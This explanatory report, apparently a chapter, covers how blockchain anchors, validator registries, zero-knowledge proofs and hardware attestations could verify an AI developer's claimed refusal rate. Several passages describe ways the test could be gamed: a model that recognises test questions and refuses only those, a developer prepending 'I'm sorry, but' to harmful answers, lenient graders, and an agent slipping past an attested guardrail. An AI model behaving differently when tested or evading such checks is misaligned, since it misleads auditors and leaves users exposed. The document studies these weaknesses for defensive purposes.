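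These flags come from patterns of behaviour, so some of them may be wrong. But every rating, real or fake, came in a validly signed transaction, and the chains recorded them all correctly. Similarly, more than 170,000 agents had joined the identity registry, but only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the chain, had a valid registration file that listed at least one working service. An auditor's note about our developer's test is worth more than these entries only because people know the auditor, who has a reputation to lose.

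### A named validator's verdict

The validation registry is the part of ERC-8004 closest to an audit. In Ethereum's text of the standard, it works in two steps:

1. The agent's owner or operator sends a request. It names a validator's address and the agent's number, and it gives the location of the data that the validator needs, with a hash of that data.
2. The named validator answers with the same hash and a number from 0 to 100, where 0 can stand for "failed" and 100 for "passed". The validator may add a tag and a link to its evidence, with a hash of the evidence.

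The contract checks that the requester is authorized and that the answer comes from the named address. It does not read the data or repeat the test. If our developer registered its model, gave a testing firm the transcripts and received a score of 100, the chain would show only that the firm's address had sent that number.

The number has no fixed meaning. The firm might send 100 because it confirmed the developer's figure, or 98 because the model refused about 98% of the requests. In the forum thread on *ERC-8004*, a participant called maceip warns that different valid claims can look alike in the registry. Another participant runs a validator that judges whether a proposed action is sound, and gives 78 as an example score. If a second validator reran a computation and sent 100 because the results matched, the registry's function for averaging an agent's scores would return 89, which describes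 neither the judgement nor the rerun. The participant proposes a fixed set of tags so that readers can separate reruns, hardware attestations, zero-knowledge proofs and judgements.

An auditor relying on the registry would need to watch for two further weaknesses. First, the developer picks the validator, and could consult several firms privately before naming the most lenient. Second, a validator may answer the same request more than once, which the standard allows so that a validator can give a provisional answer first and a firm one later. The contract stores only the latest score, so if a validator answers 40 and then 100, a reader who queries the contract sees only the 100. The earlier answer remains in the chain's history.

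*ERC-8294*, a draft extension, would let a network of independent validators replace the single validator. This addresses the concern that someone could bribe or compromise a lone validator, or that it could collude with the agent it checks. The network could require one approval, a majority or unanimity. If seven validators each had an independent 10% chance of approving a bad test, the test would pass 52% of the time under a one-approval rule and once in ten million times under unanimity.

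As of September 2026, nobody could use the official validation registry on a main network. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* listed it in April as on test networks only, while a working group was still deciding how it should handle hardware attestations. Singh reports that its designers have since withdrawn it for rework, and that teams who need validation use particular companies' services instead. The standard is still a draft, so the details above may change.

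### A proof that the contract verifies

The first draft of ERC-8004 also allowed the validator to be a smart contract. The contract checks a proof and sends the response itself if the check succeeds. A score of 100 is then much stronger evidence, because the computers that maintain the chain have run the check and agreed on its outcome. To fake the result, the developer would have to break the proof system, exploit a flaw in the contract or control the chain.

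Such checks are cheap. Groth16 is a widely used kind of zero-knowledge proof whose verification comes down to one equation with four pairings, a costly operation on points of an elliptic curve. *Groth16 Tweaks* works out the price on Ethereum as

181,150 + 6,150 × p gas, plus 4,096 gas for sending the proof,

where p is the number of public inputs, the values that the proof is about and that everyone can see. The four pairings account for 181,000 gas (45,000 plus 34,000 for each), and every public input adds one multiplication and one addition. These prices go back to Ethereum's proposal EIP-1108, which cut the charges for curve operations because they had been far above the real computing load.

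Our developer's proof might have four public inputs: a hash of the weights, a Merkle root for the requests, another for the transcripts, and the number 985. Verifying it would take about 231,000 gas, including the 21,000 that any transaction uses. That is two and a half times as much as one of the Flight Recorder's anchors, and would cost about two cents at the fees CoinLab measured on 26 November 2026.

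Contracts can check hardware attestations too, but doing so directly uses much more gas. An attestation comes with a series of certificates leading back to the manufacturer or cloud provider, and the contract has to verify their signatures. Espresso's *ZK Attestation Verification* reports that this takes 63 million gas for an attestation from Nitro, Amazon's system for isolated computing, when the contract has not seen any of the certificates before. The usual solution is to check the attestation off-chain and send the contract a zero-knowledge proof that the check was done correctly. This reduced Espresso's gas use to between 260,000 and 270,000. For attestations from Intel processors, Automata Network reports about 4 million gas for the direct check and 300,000 with a proof, which takes two to five minutes to produce.

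| What the contract does | Gas | Cost at fees of 26 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stores a hash (Flight Recorder) | 91,800 | about 1 cent |
| Verifies a Groth16 proof with four public inputs | about 231,000 | about 2 cents |
| Verifies an Amazon attestation through a proof | about 270,000 | about 3 cents |
| Verifies an Intel attestation through a proof | about 300,000 | about 3 cents |
| Verifies an Intel attestation directly | about 4 million | about 42 cents |
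| Verifies an Amazon attestation directly | about 63 million | about $6.60 |

The table leaves out the cost of making the proofs, which is small for an attestation. In January 2026, Espresso paid a proving service about 13 cents per attestation. Its total cost for each was 53 cents, compared with about $93 for the direct check at prices then. Proving that a large language model gave certain answers takes vastly more computation than proving that someone checked a few signatures.

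An auditor who has the proof can check it on a laptop and get the same answer as a contract would, without paying for on-chain verification. A bare anchor is enough to date the proof. On-chain verification is useful when software has to act on the result without waiting for an auditor. For example, a contract could release a payment to the developer only after a valid proof arrives. It also helps people who can't or won't run the check themselves, provided they trust the contract.

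### What the contract takes as given

A contract that verifies Groth16 proofs relies on a verification key, a set of numbers that someone generates in advance for one particular statement. The contract cannot check whether the key is sound. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes two live contracts whose makers had skipped the last step in generating their keys, which let anyone produce a passing proof of a false statement. The chain's computers ran both contracts exactly as written, and an attacker used invented proofs to make 29 withdrawals from one of them.

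The contract also doesn't check whether the statement being proved is the right one. If our developer's grader counts every answer containing the word "sorry" as a refusal, including answers that apologise and then comply, the proof that it counted 985 refusals would still be valid. The contract must also compare the public inputs with values fixed beforehand. If it accepts whatever hash of the weights the sender supplies, the developer can prove its result for a more cautious model than the one it sells.

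Hardware attestations have the same problem, because the contract needs a list of acceptable code. OpenZeppelin (2025), a security firm, describes a contract that compares the attested code with a trusted list only if its operator turns that check on. With the check off, a genuine attestation would not show that the processor had loaded approved code. The contract also assumes that the processor's signing keys are safe, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how researchers forged an Intel attestation that passed an on-chain check on a test network.

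Finally, someone may be able to change the contract. The code at an Ethereum address is normally fixed, but developers often publish a small contract that passes every call on to a second one, and keep the power to replace the second. Whoever holds that power could install a verifier that accepts everything, record a result and then restore the original. Each replacement is a transaction, so an auditor can discover it. The auditor should check which code was in force in the block that recorded the result, rather than the current code, and find out who can replace it. If the developer can, a verified proof on the chain adds little to the developer's word unless someone has checked that history.

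### Preserving claims and verifying them

The survey by Allen and colleagues lists "Transparent AI=Trustworthy AI" among common misconceptions about blockchains and AI. This is the belief that recording a model's training data and answers on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy. According to the same chapter, a blockchain used to register media content preserves claims about the content but does not settle whether they are true. The same limit applies to records about an AI model.

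A record of a model's training data doesn't prove that the model was trained on those data. Even someone who knew the exact data couldn't infer from them alone how the model behaves, because the training procedure and the computing environment also affect it. Someone who also knew the procedure and environment still couldn't confirm the weights by repeating the training, because most training involves randomness and gives a different result each time. Even with the weights, there is no generally effective method for finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone planted during training.

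The step about randomness is the weakest. The survey calls such a check infeasible "even in principle", but a developer that recorded every random choice and fixed the order of its arithmetic could make its training repeatable, though training would be slower. The last step holds either way, because a model with an accurately documented history can still contain a backdoor.

Allen and colleagues consider a transaction stating that model X received input Y and gave output Z. The transaction alone doesn't show that X produced Z. Hardware attestation or compute-intensive cryptography could show that, but not that X is a model anyone should rely on. The first objection applies to our developer if it anchors only the hash of its transcripts, and a proof that a contract verifies would answer it. The second objection is weaker against a modest claim about one test, such as "The model refused 985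 of these 1,000 requests." A verified proof could establish that claim without showing that the model is safe, but a reader could still mistake the verified number for a verdict on the model as a whole.

Allen and colleagues grant that blockchains help with some forms of trust. An organisation that releases a model's weights for download can publish their hash on a chain, and users can then check that their copy matches the original. Because users have the file, they need to trust the developer only to have published the right hash. Customers of a closed model, which runs on the developer's own machines, never receive the weights, so they cannot compute the hash themselves. For them, a published hash is useful only with separate evidence that it matches the model answering their requests.

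## What can a zero-knowledge proof of an AI test or audit establish?

A zero-knowledge proof of an AI test establishes that the prover knows weights w, with commitment c, that produce the given outputs and score when run on the given inputs. A verifier can check the proof without running the model.

### The statement and its two guarantees

For our developer, the full statement would be: I know weights w, a random string r, requests x₁ to x₁₀₀₀ and answers y₁ to y₁₀₀₀ such that

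- Commit(w, r) = c,
- the requests have Merkle root R and the transcripts have Merkle root T,
- yᵢ = M(w, xᵢ) for every i, and
- G(x₁, y₁) + … + G(x₁₀₀₀, y₁₀₀₀) = 985.

M is the procedure for running the model, including its architecture and its rule for choosing each word. G is the grader, which scores a refusal as 1 and anything else as 0. The verifier knows M, G, c, R, T and the number 985. The weights, requests and answers can stay secret.

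Soundness means that a prover cannot make a verifier accept a false statement, except with negligible probability. If the committed model refused only 945 of the requests, the developer can't produce a valid proof that it refused 985, even by altering its log files. Zero knowledge protects the developer, because the proof reveals nothing about the secret values except that the statement is true. The score is part of the statement, so it isn't hidden, and most current systems don't hide the architecture either.

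### From a model to a proof

The prover first rewrites the computation as an arithmetic circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications of whole numbers modulo a large prime. Weights such as 0.1237 are not whole numbers, so the prover multiplies them by a fixed scale and rounds them. For steps in a language model that are not sums or products, such as exponentials, the circuit contains a table of permitted input and output pairs, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table.

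Most of the remaining work is adding up products, and several recent systems prove it with a method called sumcheck. Suppose the prover has committed to a table of four numbers, 3, 1, 4 and 2, and claims that their sum is 10. The formula T(a, b) = 3 + a − 2b gives the four entries when a and b are 0 or 1, and it also gives values at every other pair of numbers. The check goes as follows:

1. The prover sends the line f(a) = T(a, 0) + T(a, 1) = 4 + 2a. The verifier checks that f(0) + f(1) = 10.
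2. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and computes f(5) = 14.
3. The prover sends the line g(b) = T(5, b) = 8 − 2b. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 14.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, computes g(7) = −6, and asks the prover to show that the committed table gives T(5, 7) = −6.

A prover that claimed a sum of 11 would have to send a different line in step 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so a random number from a large enough range almost certainly exposes the false claim later. Even a table with eight million entries needs only 23 rounds. To prove a whole model, the prover works backwards from the output, turning a claim about each layer's result into claims about its weights and its input, until the remaining claims concern only public data and committed values. A hash of the messages so far can supply the random numbers, which lets the prover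 publish a finished proof that anyone can check later.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculate that a cheating prover would have about a 1 in 2¹²⁷ chance of success in *zkLLMPoT*, a system for auditing language models. They assume that the commitment scheme is secure and that the program implements the circuit correctly.

### Two designs from 2024

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to model evaluations. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth between prover and verifier. The paper's software converts a trained model into a circuit. The developer runs the model on a test set as usual, then makes a proof for each input. Every proof contains a hash of the model's weights, so a verifier can confirm that the same model produced all the results.

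The developer can publish the proofs as a bundle, which also reveals the model's outputs. Outsiders can then use the outputs to calculate things the developer never reported, such as whether a face-recognition model works less well for some groups, but rivals could also use them to train a copy of the model. The developer can instead make one further proof over the whole bundle and reveal only the score, which prevents both uses.

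Proving time rose steeply with model size. An image classifier with 19,800 parameters took 3.1 seconds per proof. NanoGPT, a toy language model with 250,000 parameters, took 2,781 seconds per token (a word or part of one). It also needed a 219 GB file of proving data, although the proof itself was only 0.7 MB. If each of our developer's 1,000 answers were 100 tokens long, proving them all for this tiny model would take one machine almost nine years. South and colleagues suggest delivering answers immediately and proving them afterwards, or proving only the answers that someone challenges.

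*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system that begins with training. The trainer posts a commitment to every training example and uses public random bits to set the order of the examples. The trainer then proves each training step and posts a commitment to the final weights. Anyone can then propose an audit question, written as a function of the data and weights. The trainer computes the answer and proves that the computation used the committed data and weights.

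A zero-knowledge audit can establish more than a record of the training data. A copyright holder, for example, could ask whether any training image closely resembles one of its own. That audit cost $108 for a set of 1,020 flower pictures. It cost $0.42 to check whether a film recommender ranked an item unfairly low, with an answer accurate to within five percentage points, and $10.59 for an answer within one point. Checking how the recommender would have behaved with different inputs or settings cost $8,456, because the trainer had to prove the training twice.

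The models were small. For MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters, proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. Each proof was 9 kB and took 10 milliseconds to check. At the highest precision, the classifiers were 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points less accurate than with ordinary arithmetic. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that their method doesn't detect poisoned data. The proof of training is still valid if an attacker plants harmful examples before the trainer commits to the dataset.

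### The largest models proved so far

By 2024 there were also proof systems built specifically for language models, including zkLLM, which could produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, where it took 388.3 seconds to produce a 183 kB proof and 2.36 seconds to check it. *ZKTorch* (2025) covers more kinds of model, including the same Llama 2 model and every model in a standard industry benchmark for smaller devices.

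A paper that names a well-known model may prove only part of it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) introduces a version of DeepSeek-V3 for zero-knowledge proofs, but its benchmarks cover individual components. *NanoZK* (2026) reports proofs of under 4 kB, each for one part of one layer. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a complete run with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, in which the prover committed to all 163 chunks of the computation but proved only five, three of them chosen at random. The run took 1,259 seconds. Three random samples would miss cheating in a single chunk about 98% of the time. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of its system on nanoGPT and on GPT-2, which has 125 million parameters.

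The largest language model whose inference has been proved so far appears to be Llama 4 Maverick, with 400.7 billion parameters, of which about 16 billion are active for any one token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the system used, FlashProve, which is open source. Solberg (2026), describing a rival system in *Sable*, reports that FlashProve's proofs hide the weights and take up 18.8 MB per request. On one H100, a data-centre GPU, FlashProve proves windows of 1,024 tokens at about 111 tokens per second. If each request and its answer fitted into one window, our developer would need about two and a half hours to prove 1,000 windows.

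By default, however, each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one the model ranks as most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but under a looser rule that does not require each token to be the model's first choice. A dishonest developer might therefore have some room to steer an answer towards a refusal. FlashProve also accepts an answer that someone has cut short, so a reply that began with a warning and then complied could look like a refusal if it were cut off after the warning.

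Solberg's own system covers the whole answer, including any random choices between tokens and the decision to stop. It proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. At 6.4 cents each, 1,000 such proofs would cost $64 and take about 26 hours. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, because each one reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would reveal all of a closed model's weights. At 1,000 requests per test, our developer would reach that number after 20 tests. Solberg therefore recommends the system for open-weight models and plans to add a zero-knowledge layer.

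| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 s per token | 0.7 MB | Tiny models |
| ZkAudit, 2024 | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million | up to 328 s per image and training step | 9 kB | No language models |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 s | 183 kB | Approximates the served model |
| zkLLMPoT, October 2026 | four models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 s for 512 tokens | 17 to 20 MiB | Times are sums of separate measurements |
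| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | Not zero-knowledge |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | about 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 18.8 MB | Checks one token by default |

Proving still takes far more computing than running the model. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable, but the baselines differ, so we can't tell from these figures which system is more efficient. Either overhead would be hard to sustain for every customer's request but is manageable for a test of 1,000 requests.

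### Auditing a model and proving its training

The system by Liang and colleagues is the closest of these to our developer's problem, because it starts with an auditor who wants to choose the test:

1. The auditor decides what to measure and which scores are acceptable.
2. The developer builds the circuit for that measurement and commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test sequences and sends them.
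4. The developer runs the committed model on them and proves the score.

The order matters because a developer that knew the test first could train the model to pass it. By default, the score measures how well the model predicts given texts. For a safety audit, it could be the probability the model assigns to prewritten refusals of harmful requests. This differs from our developer's count because a model might assign a fairly high probability to a prewritten refusal and still begin its own answer with "Sure".

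Generating a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion, and checking took less than half a second. Liang and colleagues obtained these totals by timing each type of operation separately on synthetic data of the right dimensions and adding up the results. The totals are plausible estimates for a full proof, but they don't come from auditing a real model from start to finish. Although zkLLMPoT is named for a proof of training, the proof covers only an evaluation of the finished model, not how the developer trained it.

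Proving the training of a frontier model is still only a plan. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose that the trainer first publish

H(H(architecture) || Merkle root of the data || Merkle root of the initial weights)

on a public ledger. During training, the trainer would publish hashes of intermediate results, while a device installed by the auditor hashed the traffic between the computers. The auditor could then pick a step at random, and the trainer would repeat it and prove that it matched the hashes. The device is there because a trainer that produced every hash itself could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place.

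The proposal requires training to be repeatable, with operations giving identical results every time. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, enforcing this slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate a total overhead of 2% to 10% for the trainer, not counting the proofs, and about 36 months of work before a proof of concept is ready to deploy. They list thirteen open problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models such as Llama 4 Maverick, which activate only part of their weights for each token.

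Zero-knowledge audits are closer to practical for companies with smaller models. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) describe ZKMLOps in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*. This framework builds zero-knowledge proofs into model development and operation. It keeps the audit rule separate from the proof system, so a company can replace one without rewriting the other. They apply it to an audit of financial risk and find it most practical when the proof can come some time after the result.

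### What the anchor adds

A proof is undated, so it does not show whether the commitment came before the test. In the procedure of Liang and colleagues, the auditor knows that it did because the auditor waited for the commitment. A regulator who reads the same proof a year later knows only that some model with commitment c got the score. The developer and a friendly auditor could have agreed on the test first, trained a model to pass it, and then made the commitment.

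Anchoring the commitment lets any verifier see that the developer fixed its model before anyone knew which requests would be selected. Our developer would anchor c together with hashes of the circuit and the grader, and use the hash of a later block, named in advance, to select the 1,000 requests from the anchored pool. The pool needs to be large or secret enough that the developer couldn't train on all of it.

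The anchor also binds later audits to the same model and data. If a photographer asks in 2028 whether a model learned from her pictures, a trainer that anchored its dataset in 2026 can't remove them undetected before answering. Every proof includes c as a public input, so a verifier can tell whether this year's fairness audit and last year's refusal test cover the same weights. This doesn't show whether those weights are the ones serving customers.

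Anchoring can also help a proof stay credible after the cryptography behind it is broken. Many proof systems, including zkLLMPoT, rely on elliptic-curve problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Anyone with such a computer could forge new proofs, but a proof anchored in 2026 would still be credible, since nobody could have forged it then.

But commitments are easy to make, so a developer could anchor one for each of ten models and offer the most cautious model for audit. The developer should therefore announce in advance which commitment belongs to which product. FlashProve's hiding commitment can also serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. After that, the developer would need a new commitment and would have to show that it contained the same weights.

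### The model inside the proof

The circuit works with whole numbers, while models normally use floating-point arithmetic. Floating-point results can change with the hardware and the order of additions. Most systems therefore prove the computation of a rounded version of the model. In Sable, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. For FlashProve, Solberg cites disagreement at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text.

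One different token can change the rest of an answer, so the two versions will often give different answers. Their refusal rates may still be close. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the integer versions of two other Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals. But the dispute over our developer's figure concerns 40 answers in 1,000, or four points, so a 1.6-point gap would matter. A developer can avoid the problem by also giving customers the integer version, at some loss of quality. Otherwise it should report both refusal rates.

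*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead checks the floating-point computation that actually ran. The prover commits to the whole computation and proves a random sample of its parts, allowing for normal rounding errors. With the default settings, this reliably catches a provider only if at least half of the computation, measured by work, or half of the generated tokens break the rules. Lowering that threshold from half to a tenth would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the proving work by about 6.6.

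These limits suit Song's purpose of catching providers that save money by running a cheaper model, but they don't suit a refusal test. Our developer could replace the first few tokens of a harmful answer with "I'm sorry, but" and let the real model carry on, probably with a refusal. That changes only about 5% of a 100-token answer, and Song explicitly excludes such small changes from what the system guarantees to catch.

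### Faulty circuits and trusted setups

Soundness applies to the circuit as written, so if the circuit lacks a necessary condition, a prover may be able to prove a false result. A circuit can prove that a divided by c gives b, with remainder r, by checking the equation a = b × c + r. For 7 divided by 2, the right values are b = 3 and r = 1. If the circuit works modulo 17, b = 12 and r = 0 also satisfy the equation, because 12 × 2 = 24, which leaves remainder 7 when divided by 17. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues describe how a circuit can rule this out by limiting the range of the numbers. If a programmer forgot that condition, a prover could use 12 in place of 3 and change the model's output, and the proof would still pass verification.

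Such mistakes are easier to make with large models. Sable uses a prime of about 2³¹ for speed, but intermediate sums in a language model can reach 2³⁰, so Solberg had to prove for every step that no number could exceed the prime and wrap around. Table lookups raise a similar problem. A sequence of 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, which is more than the prime, and the usual lookup method is unsound with that many unless the prover splits them into smaller groups.

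FlashProve uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that its protocol is sound and zero-knowledge. The software that implements the protocol was tested but not verified this way, so it could still contain errors. An auditor should ask who has reviewed the circuit and the code, since a valid proof can't reveal a fault in either.

Some systems also need a trusted setup, in which someone generates public numbers from a secret and then destroys the secret. Anyone who kept the secret could prove false statements. South and colleagues' system relies on such a setup, as does one version of ZkAudit. More than 75 parties contributed to ZkAudit's setup, which is secure if at least one of them was honest. Carelessness can also make a setup insecure, as with the two contracts from the previous section, which accepted invented proofs because their makers had left a setup unfinished.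 Systems that rely only on hash functions, such as Sable, don't need a trusted setup. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) lists a setup without secrets among five properties that a proof system needs for this kind of work.

### A valid proof of a poor test

Even if the circuit has no faults, a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", as South and colleagues put it. If our developer keeps its requests private, a reader who sees only their Merkle root can't tell whether the requests are 1,000 different attempts to obtain dangerous information or one clumsy attempt repeated 1,000 times. Someone the reader trusts has to read or choose the requests.

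The grader raises a similar difficulty because it has to be part of the circuit. A rule that searches for the word "sorry" takes little compute to prove, but it is easy to fool. A language model would judge the answers better, but the developer would have to prove its computation as well. If people grade the answers, their judgement can't be proved mathematically, and the best available evidence is a signed statement.

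Scaramuzza and colleagues recall the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel engines detected laboratory tests and cut their emissions during them. A zero-knowledge proof would catch a developer that swapped in a different model for the test, but not one whose model had learned to recognise test questions and refuse them, because the same weights would produce both the refusals in the test and the harmful answers outside it.

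## What can a hardware attestation establish?

A hardware attestation can establish that a known program ran on committed requests and weights and counted 985 refusals, which is almost the same statement that a zero-knowledge proof can establish. Because the program runs as ordinary software, it needs no circuit and no rounding to whole numbers, and a second language model can grade the answers. But the verifier has to trust the maker of the hardware and whoever physically controls it.

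### Measuring, committing and signing

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or change. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program ran there. Jin and colleagues describe it for a public program f that takes a public input x and a secret input s, and returns r = f(x, s). For our developer, f is the test software, including the grader. The public input x holds hashes of the weights and requests, the secret input s holds the weights and requests themselves, and r is the number 985. The procedure has five steps:

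1. The platform loads f and computes a hash of it, m, known as the measurement.
2. The program hashes the weights and requests it receives, and stops if the results differ from the hashes in x. Then it runs the test.
3. The program computes d = Hash(x, r) and asks the platform for an attestation.
4. The platform puts m and d into a document and signs it with a key that the machine's owner can't read, and adds the certificates for that key.
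5. The verifier checks the signature and certificates, compares m with the measurement of the published program, and computes d again from x and r.

A document the developer made up would have no valid signature. Switching to a more lenient grader would change m, and editing the result from 945 to 985 would change d.

The measurement covers only what the platform loaded in step 1. Model weights are usually too large to include, so the program has to hash them when it receives them. If the program omits the comparison in step 2, the developer could supply a more cautious model and still get a genuine attestation.

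To know which m to expect, a verifier must be able to build exactly the same program from the published source code. That can be difficult on commercial clouds. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google publishes the start-up firmware of its confidential machines without the source code, and the main measurement on Microsoft's Intel machines covers a layer of Microsoft's own software instead of the customer's system. A verifier who accepts an attestation from either cloud therefore also trusts software that outsiders can't fully check.

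### Auditing a model without seeing it

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use remote attestation to let an auditor test a model whose weights the developer won't share, with questions that the auditor won't share either. Their protocol has three steps:

1. *Preparation* (optional). The developer loads its model into a TEE, which makes a compressed version and attests that it came from the original.
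2. *Audit*. The developer sends the model to a fresh TEE, and the auditor sends the test code and questions. Each first checks the TEE's attestation, then encrypts its files so that only that TEE can read them. The TEE runs the test and attests to the hashes of the model and the test, together with the score.
3. *Use*. Another TEE serves the model to customers. It looks up the earlier attestations and refuses to run a model whose hash differs from the audited one. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit score.

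The attestations from the first two steps go into a public transparency log. The third step lets customers check that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested, which neither a bare anchor nor a zero-knowledge proof of a test can do. The audit releases only a single overall score, so our developer would want the test code to also output a Merkle root of the transcripts. An auditor could then ask to read some of the transcripts later.

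The prototype ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. These enclaves can't use a GPU, so the model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave. If each of our developer's 1,000 answers were 100 tokens long, the test would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80. The same work would cost $2.61 on an ordinary machine with the same number of processor cores, and $0.12 on the GPU.

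Schnabl and colleagues summarise these overheads as 2.2 times the cost of a CPU and 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the second figure compares the ordinary CPU with the GPU. By their prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. They expect an overhead as low as 5 times on GPUs that support confidential computing, the industry's name for work inside TEEs.

The weights also had to be compressed to four bits each to fit in memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed one scored 58.9% on the GPU. Their rates of toxic answers were much closer, at 2.4% and 2.6% (12 and 13 out of 500). The preparation step shows where a compressed model came from, but not that it refuses the same requests as the original.

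Newer designs use GPUs. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes attestations for large generative models that run on Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's protection needs a TEE on the main processor. An attestation from such a system is therefore only as trustworthy as the main processor's part of it.

### Attesting a guardrail

Testing a whole model is slow, and a developer has to repeat it whenever the model changes. Jin and colleagues attest only the guardrail, which stays the same while the developer changes the agent behind it. A public wrapper program contains the guardrail and handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The platform measures the wrapper, and then the developer loads its private agent as the secret input.

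The researchers tried this on Nitro Enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, which they ran as a Telegram chatbot that users could ask for an attestation. Running inside the enclave made the agent's answers and the guardrail's checks 25% to 38% slower. Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5. The enclave needed a machine with much more memory, which cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1. In 210 simulated attacks, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code, the agent's response or a byte of the attestation, and the altered version failed verification every time.

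The guardrail was much less reliable. In one experiment it was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard missed 46% of the unsafe items (a recall of 0.54), and 41% of the items it flagged were safe (a precision of 0.59). Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.56. Every attestation could therefore be valid while nearly half of the unsafe content got through. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety.

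The prototype's attestations are weaker still because Llama Guard and the agent's model ran on an outside company's servers. The attestation shows that the wrapper sent the text to that company, but not which model the company used to answer. Another weakness is that the platform doesn't measure the agent. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may find a way around the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text prompts.

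### A commercial system with an anchor

Verifiers can check the attestations in both designs without a blockchain. An anchor would add a date that doesn't depend on the platform's signing key, so someone who later stole the key couldn't backdate an attestation.

EQTY Lab, a start-up, turned this combination into a product called Verifiable Compute, which it announced with Intel and NVIDIA in December 2024. TEEs on the two companies' chips produce an attestation for each step of a computation. The software compiles the attestations into a file called a manifest and anchors it on Hedera, a public ledger governed by a council of companies (Hedera, 2024).

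Morrison, in *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a talk for EQTY Lab, explains that the certificates record which data and code a step used, where it ran and who ran it. The manifest leaves out the data and model details, so an auditor can follow the steps without seeing either. In a demonstration with MindEye 2, a medical-imaging model, the records showed that the work ran on Intel and NVIDIA chips in North Carolina, and an outside auditor could verify the benchmark results without repeating them. Attestations can show only which program ran, although Morrison also describes the system as providing "correctness".

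The only performance figures come from the companies. Morrison puts the computing overhead at 10%. Hedera's *Bringing trust to AI on next generation hardware from NVIDIA and Intel* (2025) cites a 400,000-fold improvement over "conventional cryptographic methods" on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, without naming the methods or the test. It is also unclear how many people use the product. The original announcement promised a launch in early 2025, but the later case study says in one place that the product has launched and in another gives its launch date as 2026. Hedera says a dozen government agencies worked with EQTY Lab on the product's development, but does not give the number of customers.

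Hedera's best argument for the anchor is that its timestamp shows whether an attestation was made before a flaw in the chip was discovered or after a patch was installed. Hedera argues that verifiers can trust attestations from either period. This matters because researchers have repeatedly forged attestations since 2025.

### Forged attestations

| Attack | Made public | What the attacker needs | What the researchers showed |
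|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Physical access and under $1,000 of equipment | A forged Intel attestation got a machine into a blockchain's test network |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access and under $1,000 of equipment | An Intel attestation with a nonsensical measurement passed at the highest trust level |
| BadFuse | May 2026 | Control of the server's software and firmware | The root secret of an AMD chip, which allows forged reports for any firmware version |
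| DDRop | September 2026 | Control of the server, brief physical access and $159 of parts | An Intel chip signed a report with another program's measurement |
| Mior | November 2026 | Control of the server's software and firmware, and a device such as a graphics card | An AMD chip signed a report with another program's measurement |

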